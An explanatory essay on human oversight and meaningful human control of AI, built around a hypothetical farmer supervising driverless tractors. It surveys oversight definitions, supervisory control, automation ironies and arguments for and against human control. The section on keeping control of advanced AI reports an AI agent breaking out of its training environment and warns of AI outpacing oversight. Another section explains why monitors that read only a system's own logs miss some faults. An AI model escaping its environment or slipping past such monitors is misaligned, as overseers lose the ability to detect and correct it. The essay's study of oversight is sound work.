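# Meaningful human oversight of AI: how people keep control of automated work, on farms and elsewhere

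## What human oversight of AI is and what it asks of people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system while it is in use and intervening to reduce harm. The person who does this is called an overseer. Hospitals need overseers for software that reads scans, employers for software that sorts job applications, and farms for self-driving tractors. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems, and technology companies promise it to their customers. Engineers were already studying in the 1970s how one person can direct a machine that does much of its work alone.

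A hypothetical example shows why oversight is difficult. One farmer is responsible for four driverless tractors that work through the night. Before dark, the farmer marks the field boundaries on a map, gives each machine its job and sets a wind speed above which the two sprayers must stop. A phone beside the bed sounds an alarm if a tractor halts, and a button in the app stops all four. At three in the morning, the wind sensor on one sprayer sticks at a low reading, so the machine keeps spraying and herbicide drifts over a hedge onto a neighbour's vegetables. The alarm doesn't sound because no tractor has halted, and the map still shows all four as green dots.

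The farmer chose the goals and the limits, the stop button works, and the neighbour will know whom to blame. But nothing on the phone gave the farmer a reason to press the button. What would have to be true of the farmer, the machines and the arrangements around them for the farmer to be in control? More farmers may soon face this question. In Precision Farming Dealer's *What a Rise in AI Means for Agriculture*, Australian researchers expect AI to let fewer people supervise more machines, which would make farming "more white-collar and professional".

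### A working definition

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to define human oversight, partly in response to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting definition. Human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

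"Deliberate" oversight means that somebody has to assign the task, train the person who gets it and give that person a place in the organisation, rather than rely on whoever happens to be near the machine. Even on a one-person farm, keeping watch during set hours of the night differs from sleeping next to a phone.

"Distributed" means that several people who see different things can share the work. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer watches many cases for a gradual loss of accuracy and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. They call these layers real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and one person may have a role in more than one. Similarly, the tractor manufacturer's engineers could compare wind readings from many machines and would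 probably find the stuck sensor sooner than the farmer. But sharing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible, a risk the group found when it applied its planning template to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

Monitoring a system means comparing what it does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The overseer needs cues that something is wrong, and must notice them and interpret them correctly. The farmer's arrangement failed at the first step, because the only cue to the drift was the machine's own measurement, which was wrong.

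An overseer can intervene by stopping a machine, correcting an output, passing a case to someone else, or having the system retrained or redesigned. Each of these requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough power to carry it out. The farmer had the power to act but didn't understand enough to see the need. In other settings, people lack both. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

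Effectiveness comes in three forms, each harder to reach than the one before:

- **Handover:** people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- **Error detection:** people find faulty behaviour and decide whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** people correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

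Under this definition, oversight is effective only if it prevents harm, so an overseer who has a title, a screen and a button but prevents nothing does not count. This makes effectiveness hard to judge where accidents are rare. After a year without accidents, the farmer cannot tell whether the oversight worked or whether there was nothing to catch. The word "sufficient" also leaves open how much risk may remain, and somebody has to decide that before the tractors leave the yard.

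Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that laws and guidelines call for effective oversight without treating it as an ability people must develop. They propose teaching it at every level from school to professional training. Their underlying point is fair, since appointing someone as an overseer does not make them able to oversee. But the proposal is theoretical and its measuring instruments are still in development, so it is of little help yet in judging a particular arrangement.

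### What "orchestrator" adds

Most of what the farmer did to control the tractors happened before dark, and "overseer" describes that part badly. The current word for it is "orchestrator", meaning a person who sets the goals, divides the work, sets the limits and can stop the system, without doing or checking every step. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) quotes Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce, who described the role similarly, writing that people "aren't always rowing the boat" but are steering the ship.

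The word "orchestrator" has no settled technical definition, and people who use it disagree about how much checking the job involves and whether an orchestrator is a person or software. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of software developers, one participant reported moving "from executing every step myself to orchestrating work streams". Another wrote of "AI orchestrators" that plan, code and review each other's work.

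*Agentsway* (2025) describes a method for software teams that include AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its "Human Orchestrator" interprets the business goals, approves the plan before any agent starts on it, and validates the task lists and code the agents produce. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) describes a lighter role, in which one coordinator uses a single conversational interface to call on several agent workflows, each covering a business function, and approves only certain actions, depending on the risk.

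The orchestrator of a business process may be a person, a set of fixed rules or an AI agent, according to *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026). Its example of a human orchestrator is a detective who makes the decisions but leaves searches of criminal records to a rule-based system and the analysis of digital evidence to AI. In *Human Tool* (2026), the AI orchestrates and calls on people when it needs their judgment. A buyer whose supplier says a system is "orchestrated" therefore still has to ask who sets the goals and who can stop the work.

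*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a collection of working patterns, describes delegation as an arrangement in which the person specifies the workflow and verifies results selectively. This frees the person for higher-level work, but it also means "disengaging with the output". An orchestrator who disengages loses knowledge needed to tell when to stop the machines. A farmer who orchestrates the work in the evening therefore still needs some form of oversight at three in the morning, because orchestrating does not replace overseeing.

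Two more terms describe a person's role while the system runs. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect without a human contribution, such as an approval. With a human on the loop, as in the farmer's case, the system acts by default and a person can veto, change or stop what it does. Companies use "human in the loop" loosely. Axios found that they apply it to people who give an assistant its instructions, people who take over at key moments such as entering payment details, and people who review finished work.

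### Supervisory control

Johann Laux, who leads a project on the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls human oversight "at the same time very old and very new". The old part is engineering research on supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people at the surface control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to semiautonomous machines, which do part of the job on their own under a person's supervision.

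In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control as everything a human supervisor does when interacting, through a computer, with a complex and semiautomatic process. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the state of the process, acting on it and sensing the result, without waiting for the person. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information back.

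The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In this way, one supervisor can oversee many low-level systems, as the farmer does with four tractors.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene, and learn from what happened. The cycle contains loops of different lengths. The supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring. Intervening leads to new instructions over a longer interval, and learning changes the plans only over a long period. If the farmer had found the drift at dawn and fitted a second wind sensor to each sprayer, that would have been an example of the longest loop, because the sensors would protect next month's vegetables but come too late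 for last night's.

According to their report, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in such a system at once, so the system should supply only the information a decision needs, in a form the person understands, and alert them when something may need attention. Trust matters as much as information, and the supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not it deserves that trust. People who trust it too little spend their time checking low-level functions, and if their trust falls far enough, they would rather do the job themselves. The farmer had the opposite problem, because the system seemed more trustworthy than it was.

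Sheridan's five-step scheme still describes much of the work of supervising AI coding agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct these agents on their own tasks and asked them to draw how they supervised. The five steps became seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). Some of the resemblance may come from the method, because the researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew, though they told them not to feel bound by it. The additions are more informative, since the separate stages for waiting and reviewing suggest that much of this supervision happens after the agent has acted.

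Sheridan's framework also fits AI agents poorly because, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it was developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. An instrument can show whether a valve is open, but not whether an AI agent has summarized a contract correctly. The paper also observes that the more automated a process is, the less anyone can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. It concludes that people must state more of their reasons and limits before the agent starts.

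### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what goes wrong when people oversee automated systems. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge noted that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest ones. These usually amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

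Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average when they have had the least practice. They also lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone woken by an alarm doesn't have that time.

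Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Basic monitoring therefore has to be done with alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

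A deeper problem is that the person must check a machine installed because it decides better than people do. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, no one can verify its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. This point is an argument, while the points about skill and attention rest on studies, and it has less force when a result is easier to check than to produce. A farmer who could never compute the best route for four tractors can see at a glance that a strip is still unsprayed. The argument applies more strongly to herbicide drifting in the dark, which the farmer can't easily see.

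Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, having them practice on simulators, and designing automation to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it can no longer be controlled. All of these take resources, and Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. The first people to monitor an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would lack.

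Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues much the same about AI agents, that using them for a long time wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. It is a position paper that relies on earlier automation research, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described, and nothing about AI obviously removes it. Laux adds that agents work too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully without AI tools of their own, and compares the result to a hall of mirrors. Bainbridge's question about the broken alarm also applies to those tools.

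### The decisions in order

Setting up control over the tractors, or judging whether that control is real, involves a series of decisions, each of which depends on the one before. The first is what the control is for, because protecting the neighbour's vegetables, keeping someone answerable and preserving the farmer's say over the farm call for different arrangements. The purpose determines the standard the control must meet, often called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The law may then require more. The next step is to choose whether people approve each step, hold a veto, review afterwards or set limits in advance, and to give overseers the information, time and authority they need for that role. The last is to test whether they catch the errors they are there to catch. Even where the decisions are the same, the answers will differ between a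 vineyard sprayer, a harvest forecast, a car, a weapon and a software agent.

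## Deciding what human control is for: the arguments for and against it

The farmer with four driverless tractors could respond to the drifting herbicide in several ways. A second wind sensor would make the same harm less likely. A contract with the manufacturer would settle who pays for the vegetables. An agreement with the neighbour about the wind limit would give a say to the person who bears the risk. People argue for human control of AI for the same reasons, which are to reduce harm, settle who is liable and give a say to those at risk. They also argue that some decisions about people should be made by people, and that humanity could lose control of advanced AI altogether. These arguments have different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

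### Catching errors

The most common argument for human control is that a person who checks an AI system makes harm less likely, because people notice some of the mistakes that machines miss. Governments like this argument because human checking seems to combine the consistency of an algorithm with the judgment of an official who knows the case.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) presents evidence that people do not reliably notice the mistakes. Green collected 41 policy documents on such oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. In a typical case, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Green compared what the policies require of people with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies describe.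 One practical reason, which Green gives in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases to review and little time.

A law may permit a doubtful algorithm on condition that an official reviews its results. If the review doesn't work, the condition has given legitimacy to a system that legislators might otherwise have refused. The public feels safer than it is, and the vendor and the agency can blame the official when something goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of polluting companies. They point out that some rules apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a person in name only.

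Green's critique covers oversight in which a person judges an individual output when the algorithm produces it. It doesn't apply to the engineer who compares wind readings from many sprayers, or the buyer who decides against a sprayer with a single sensor. Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone, either. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only if it gains approval. The agency is right to bear this burden of proof, because the safety argument for human checking holds only where somebody has shown that the checking works.

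### Having someone to answer for harm

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, credit the idea to the philosophers Andreas Matthias, who described it in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, who applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. On this argument, people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Nobody can then fairly be held responsible for some harms, unless a person keeps enough control over the machine.

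In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) define a responsibility gap more cautiously, as a situation in which responsibility is inherently difficult to attribute. Many people contribute to an AI system, and its workings can hide what each of them did.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the number of people involved. Kiener argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people, and that the hard part is dealing with them all. The herbicide case fits this view quite well. The manufacturer sold a sprayer that relied on one wind sensor, someone serviced it without testing the sensor, and the farmer went to bed. Courts can also refuse to accept a responsibility gap. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air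 Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a discount was available after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some forms of legal liability require only a simple kind of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The neighbour can therefore receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. An organisation that only wants victims to be paid may need clear contracts and insurance more than it needs an overseer. It is harder to hold someone responsible when the purpose is blame or punishment, as with a war crime.

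Organisations that close the gap carelessly can create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The farmer, who has a stop button but no reliable information about the wind, is close to this position. An organisation that only wants someone to blame can most easily get this by appointing a person who can do nothing. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they also have the information and the power to act.

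### Giving people a human decision

TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* describes an applicant who loses a job because a hiring algorithm misjudges them. The applicant wants somebody to provide "the dignified consideration each job seeker deserves". On this view, anyone subject to a serious decision is entitled to have another person think about their case. The complaint is about who decides, so a more accurate algorithm would not resolve it.

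Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven separate a factual objection to autonomous weapons from a moral one. The factual objection is that robots of the near future cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionate force as the laws of war require. Better technology might remove that objection. The moral objection, which the Holy See has made, is that it is wrong to let a machine control a human being's life and death, however advanced the machine is.

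Green makes a version of this argument for ordinary government decisions. Green argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, because an algorithm applies rules fixed beforehand and cannot adapt them to a new kind of case. Green also cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. The point about fixed rules fits the risk scores of 2022 better than it fits current language models, which can respond to unusual circumstances that an applicant describes. A lasting argument therefore has to rest on the value of being considered by a person.

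The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human officials can be hurried, biased or inconsistent, and an applicant might reasonably prefer the more accurate process. The disagreement is over whether human consideration matters in itself or only because it used to produce better results. If it matters only for its results, the argument for it fails wherever machines decide better. Even people who value it in itself gain nothing from a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file, because that is too little time to consider the case.

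The argument also applies to only some decisions. Nobody is entitled to a human decision about a spray nozzle, but if the farm uses software to choose its seasonal workers, rejected applicants have the same complaint as the applicant in TU Delft's example.

### Keeping power open to challenge

An algorithm that decides who receives a benefit exercises power over people. In a democracy, those people expect to learn of the decision, to be able to challenge it, and to have some influence over whoever made the rules. Green notes that automated decisions often fall short of this because the people affected receive no notice and cannot meaningfully inspect the decision. Abbink and colleagues describe a broader political ideal, that society should keep some control over how technology develops instead of letting technology determine how people live.

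Oxford researcher Johann Laux proposes building this kind of control through "institutionalised distrust". Democracies have elections, courts and separate powers because they assume that officials may fail or abuse their position. Laux assumes the same of overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. Overseers should therefore have to justify their decisions, and other people should be able to review those decisions. Laux agrees with Green that overseers are unreliable, and treats this as a problem for institutions to solve.

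A serious objection to the democratic argument is that human decision-makers are not necessarily democratic. Governments adopted algorithms partly to limit the discretion of unelected officials, which can be arbitrary or biased. Handing that discretion back may make decisions harder to challenge, since a published rule is easier to dispute than an official's impression of a case. The democratic argument therefore gives little support for adding an overseer, but it is a good reason to give affected people a way to contest the system, its rules and its overseers.

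Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also looks beyond the single overseer, arguing that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people their decisions affect. The essay relies largely on research into how professional expertise develops, so its claim about AI oversight is more a hypothesis than a finding. The claim does fit the farm, where the neighbour needs to see the spraying records and have some way to dispute the wind limit. Having another person watch the farmer's phone would provide neither.

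### Keeping control of advanced AI

AI systems are quickly becoming more capable and increasingly help to build their successors. If they outgrow people's ability to understand and correct them, people may be unable to reverse this. People should therefore keep AI's capabilities from outpacing their ability to oversee it, even if this slows progress. Britain's prime minister and the leaders of OpenAI both published versions of this argument on 30 November 2026.

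Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human direction. Burnham asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

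- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines. Behind the proposal is a warning that AI could advance faster than the ability to oversee it. Burnham said the UK's AI Security Institute believes this could happen but is not sure, as ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

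*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes a threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

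In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism has some force, because Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit lies, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Still, a limit tied to people's ability to monitor models would be real if somebody measured that ability and enforced the limit. OpenAI has also already accepted some delay. Constantin reports that in September the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its training environment.

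US President Donald Trump rejects international guardrails and prioritizes winning the AI race against China. The main question in the dispute over guardrails is whether a country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Altman and Brockman take this risk seriously, so they want rules that all labs share.

"Humans must remain in control" also does not specify which humans. Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If one company controlled a superintelligence, humans would be in control, but according to the democratic argument, that would be a failure.

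### When human control makes things worse

For some tasks, AI does better alone than with a person who can overrule it. Human control then makes the work slower and less accurate, which can lead to deaths when the task is keeping people safe. Abbink and colleagues, who favour meaningful human control, warn against overrating it, pointing out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk. They add that if results are what matter morally, there may even be a duty to replace human operators with machines that protect people better.

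A careful overseer can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. The overseer corrects 10 of the errors but also overturns 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, adding about 20 new errors. The total rises from 20 to about 30. As the system improves, the overseer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. This example is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Wilson and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring where the AI alone outperformed the people alone.

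This is a sound objection to the safety argument. If people add more errors than they remove, safety is a reason to take them out of that step. But a system's average record is a poor guide to how it will perform when a sensor sticks, so somebody still has to establish that the AI is better at this task and notice when it no longer is.

Accuracy also has no direct bearing on the other purposes of human control. A rejected worker may be entitled to human consideration, and a neighbour to a say in the wind limit, whether or not the machine makes fewer mistakes. However, human control for these purposes has drawbacks, and anyone who insists on it should be willing to state them. An ambulance service that requires a human decision on every call ought to know how much the delay harms its patients.

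### Is human judgment structurally necessary?

In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues argue that human judgment is a structural requirement of AI systems that serve human purposes, even when machines do all the routine checking. If this argument worked, it would limit how far the case against control could go. They support it with three formal results about "anchors", the points at which outside information or human-authorised standards enter a system.

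The most useful result is that a monitor that reads only a system's own records can't detect a problem that leaves those records unchanged. For example, the wind might be low one night and high on another, when the sensor has stuck at the same low reading. If the sprayer's log is identical on both nights, no monitor that reads only the log can be right about both, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. Telling the two nights apart requires information from outside the log.

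Li and colleagues also show that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it will keep its goal forever. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no computer can solve. They conclude that checks have to continue while a system runs. The result covers every possible program over an unlimited future, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a particular system will keep its goal for a fixed period.

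The third result is a formula for spacing the checks. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct. A run of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this lower bound from falling below a target τ, a run between checks can have at most ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99 per cent of the faulty results that reach it and spoils no correct ones, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is at most 3.8 per cent.

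The 99 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the guarantee depends heavily on it. If a checker repairs half of the faulty results, the same formula gives an upper limit of 89 per cent, which is hardly a guarantee. Li and colleagues accept that each deployment has to measure how well its checks work.

This mathematics does not show that a person must do the checking. A second wind sensor can supply the missing information, and software can carry out the checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that checks can be further apart as systems become more reliable. They base their conclusion about people on a separate premise, that a system serving human purposes has a goal authorised by some person or institution, and that only a person or institution with that authority may change it. This premise is nearly true by definition, but it is also a claim about who should have authority,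 which no theorem about computers can establish. Li and colleagues also treat who may revise a goal as a normative question.

The paper gives good reasons to bring in outside information and a plausible reason for people to keep the power to set and revise goals, but no reason for a person to approve every output. The farmer could meet the paper's requirement by choosing the wind limit and having two independent sensors monitor the wind.

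### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

The purpose of human control determines where in the process a person should be. If the aim is to prevent harm, the right place is wherever people improve the results, which may be the design office. If an organisation needs someone to answer for a system, it can choose the position more freely, provided the role is clear and comes with enough power. If the aim is to give a job applicant a human decision, a person has to decide at the end of the process, because a manager who approved the software a year ago has not considered the applicant.

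People also need different information for each purpose. Someone overseeing a system for safety may need little more than a list of the conditions in which it fails. A rejected applicant needs the reasons for the rejection, in enough detail to dispute them.

| Purpose | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Evidence that people reduce errors at the point where they act | A second wind sensor that stops the sprayer automatically |
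| Having someone to answer | A named person or organisation, with information and power to match the responsibility | A contract that says who tests the sensors and who pays for damage |
| Giving people a human decision | A person who considers the individual case and makes the final decision | A manager who reads each seasonal worker's application |
| Keeping power open to challenge | Notice, reasons, and a way to change the decision or the rule | Spraying records and a complaints procedure for neighbours |
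| Keeping control of advanced AI | Limits on developers, with outside checks and enforcement | An international agreement on capability thresholds |

One arrangement rarely serves every purpose. A manager who reads all the applications gives each worker a human decision but may make the selection less accurate. An automatic stop protects the vegetables but gives the neighbour no say. A farm that wants to serve two purposes may therefore need two arrangements. Keeping humanity in control of superintelligence is a task for governments and AI developers, and the farmer can't accomplish it by overseeing four tractors.

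## Setting the standard: what makes human control meaningful

Once a farm has decided what human control is for, it needs a standard for judging whether that control is real. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most governments and scholars accepted it as an ideal but have never agreed on a definition.

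In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to set a standard for meaningful human control that engineers could use. They started from the older philosophical problem of when people are in control of their own actions.

### From a person's actions to a machine's

Every human action has causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists hold that people can still be responsible for what they do, while some other philosophers think responsibility requires a special power to escape those causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory for a practical reason. The theory bases responsibility on the right connection between a person's reasons and what happens, and that connection could run through a machine. If responsibility required a special human power instead, handing any decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it.

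The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this connection "guidance control", and it has two conditions. The first is that the process that produces the action must respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go out, such as a person in the street who needs help, and still be unable to do it. The second is that the process must be the person's own, which excludes actions that result from brainwashing or manipulation. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the result, because they chose to rely on a method they knew to be random.

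Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting machines as part of the process. A farmer who sprays with a robot acts through their own decisions, the robot's software and the instructions that connect them. In this larger system, the first condition becomes "tracking" and the second "tracing".

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. A good record isn't enough to show this. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

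One example is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier relied on the snow to identify wolves. It sorted new pictures correctly as long as they followed the same pattern, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Suppose the farmer buys a robot that finds weeds with a camera and sprays them, but cannot measure wind. The farmer's reasons include killing the weeds and sparing the neighbour's vegetables. We can test whether the robot tracks each reason by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same. When the weeds change, the robot sprays where they are and leaves bare soil alone, so it tracks the reason to kill them. When the wind rises, it sprays exactly as before, so it does not track the reason to spare the vegetables. It would fail this second test even after a month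 of calm nights in which no herbicide had crossed the hedge.

The sprayer with the stuck sensor fails less obviously. Its designers meant it to respond to wind, but it responds to a sensor reading, which can differ from the actual wind, just as there can be snow without a wolf.

The farmer may be able to fix this without changing the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The farmer could likewise use the robot only in a closed greenhouse, where wind can't carry the spray to the neighbour. Tracking also doesn't have to be perfect. Somebody has to decide how reliably the system must respond, and the standard should be stricter next to a vegetable field than in the middle of a large farm.

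### Tracing

The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink before driving. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, the crash traces back to that person instead.

Responsibility for an automated system can extend beyond its user. An airline pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the plane's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their job properly, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to make the system reasonably easy for users to check.

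A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use satisfies two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The spraying robot could easily fail here too. The farmer might accept responsibility for whatever leaves the field but assume that any modern sprayer stops in high wind. The engineer who designed the robot might know that it doesn't, but regard drift as the farmer's problem. Each of them would then meet only one of the two requirements. The failure would be more complete if nobody on the farm understood drift at all.

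This failure is cheaper to fix than the missing sensor. The manufacturer can say plainly that the robot doesn't measure wind, and the farmer can learn how far droplets travel. A farmer who knows both will keep the robot in the shed on windy nights. The robot hasn't improved, but the farm as a whole now responds to wind. Tracing is useful before an accident as well as after one, because it puts somebody in a position to prevent the harm.

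### Why a person at the controls is neither enough nor always necessary

A person can be at the controls without having meaningful control, as in the example of the farmer's stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more extreme case, in which a person's only task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They add that an operator may have no influence over the most important parts of the process.

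People don't always have to be present to have control, because they can exercise it through technology, at a distance and after a delay. A farmer who understands drift, sets a sensible wind limit and has reliable sensors to enforce it may have meaningful control while asleep. However, written procedures alone don't guarantee meaningful control. In the debate over weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a procedure can require a commander to assess a system without understanding it well enough to do so.

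Their account also implies that meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Suppose the farmer knows about the drift, doesn't care about the neighbour, and sends the robot out in a strong wind. By their reasoning about a commander who deliberately orders an unlawful attack, the robot is under meaningful human control, because it does what the farmer wants and the farmer is plainly to blame. This makes sense as an account of blame, but it is odd to say that a robot spraying the neighbour's vegetables is responding to the relevant moral reasons.

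### Whose reasons count

The oddity arises because "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is a consideration a person acts on, such as the farmer's wish to finish tonight. A normative reason is a fact that really counts for or against an action, such as the harm to the vegetables. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines his proposal in detail. On this reading, the robot that sprays in a strong wind fails the tracking condition, whatever its owner wants.

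The proposal fits the theory it comes from. Addicts who act on a craving have a motivating reason but can't respond to the good reasons to stop, which is why their control is impaired. But the proposal also leaves a lot to the machine's judgment. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

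Normative reasons also aren't enough to assign responsibility. If the harm to the vegetables is a reason for everybody to prevent drift, we can't tell from the robot's response to that reason whether the farmer, the manufacturer or a passer-by is responsible, so we need tracing to determine who is.
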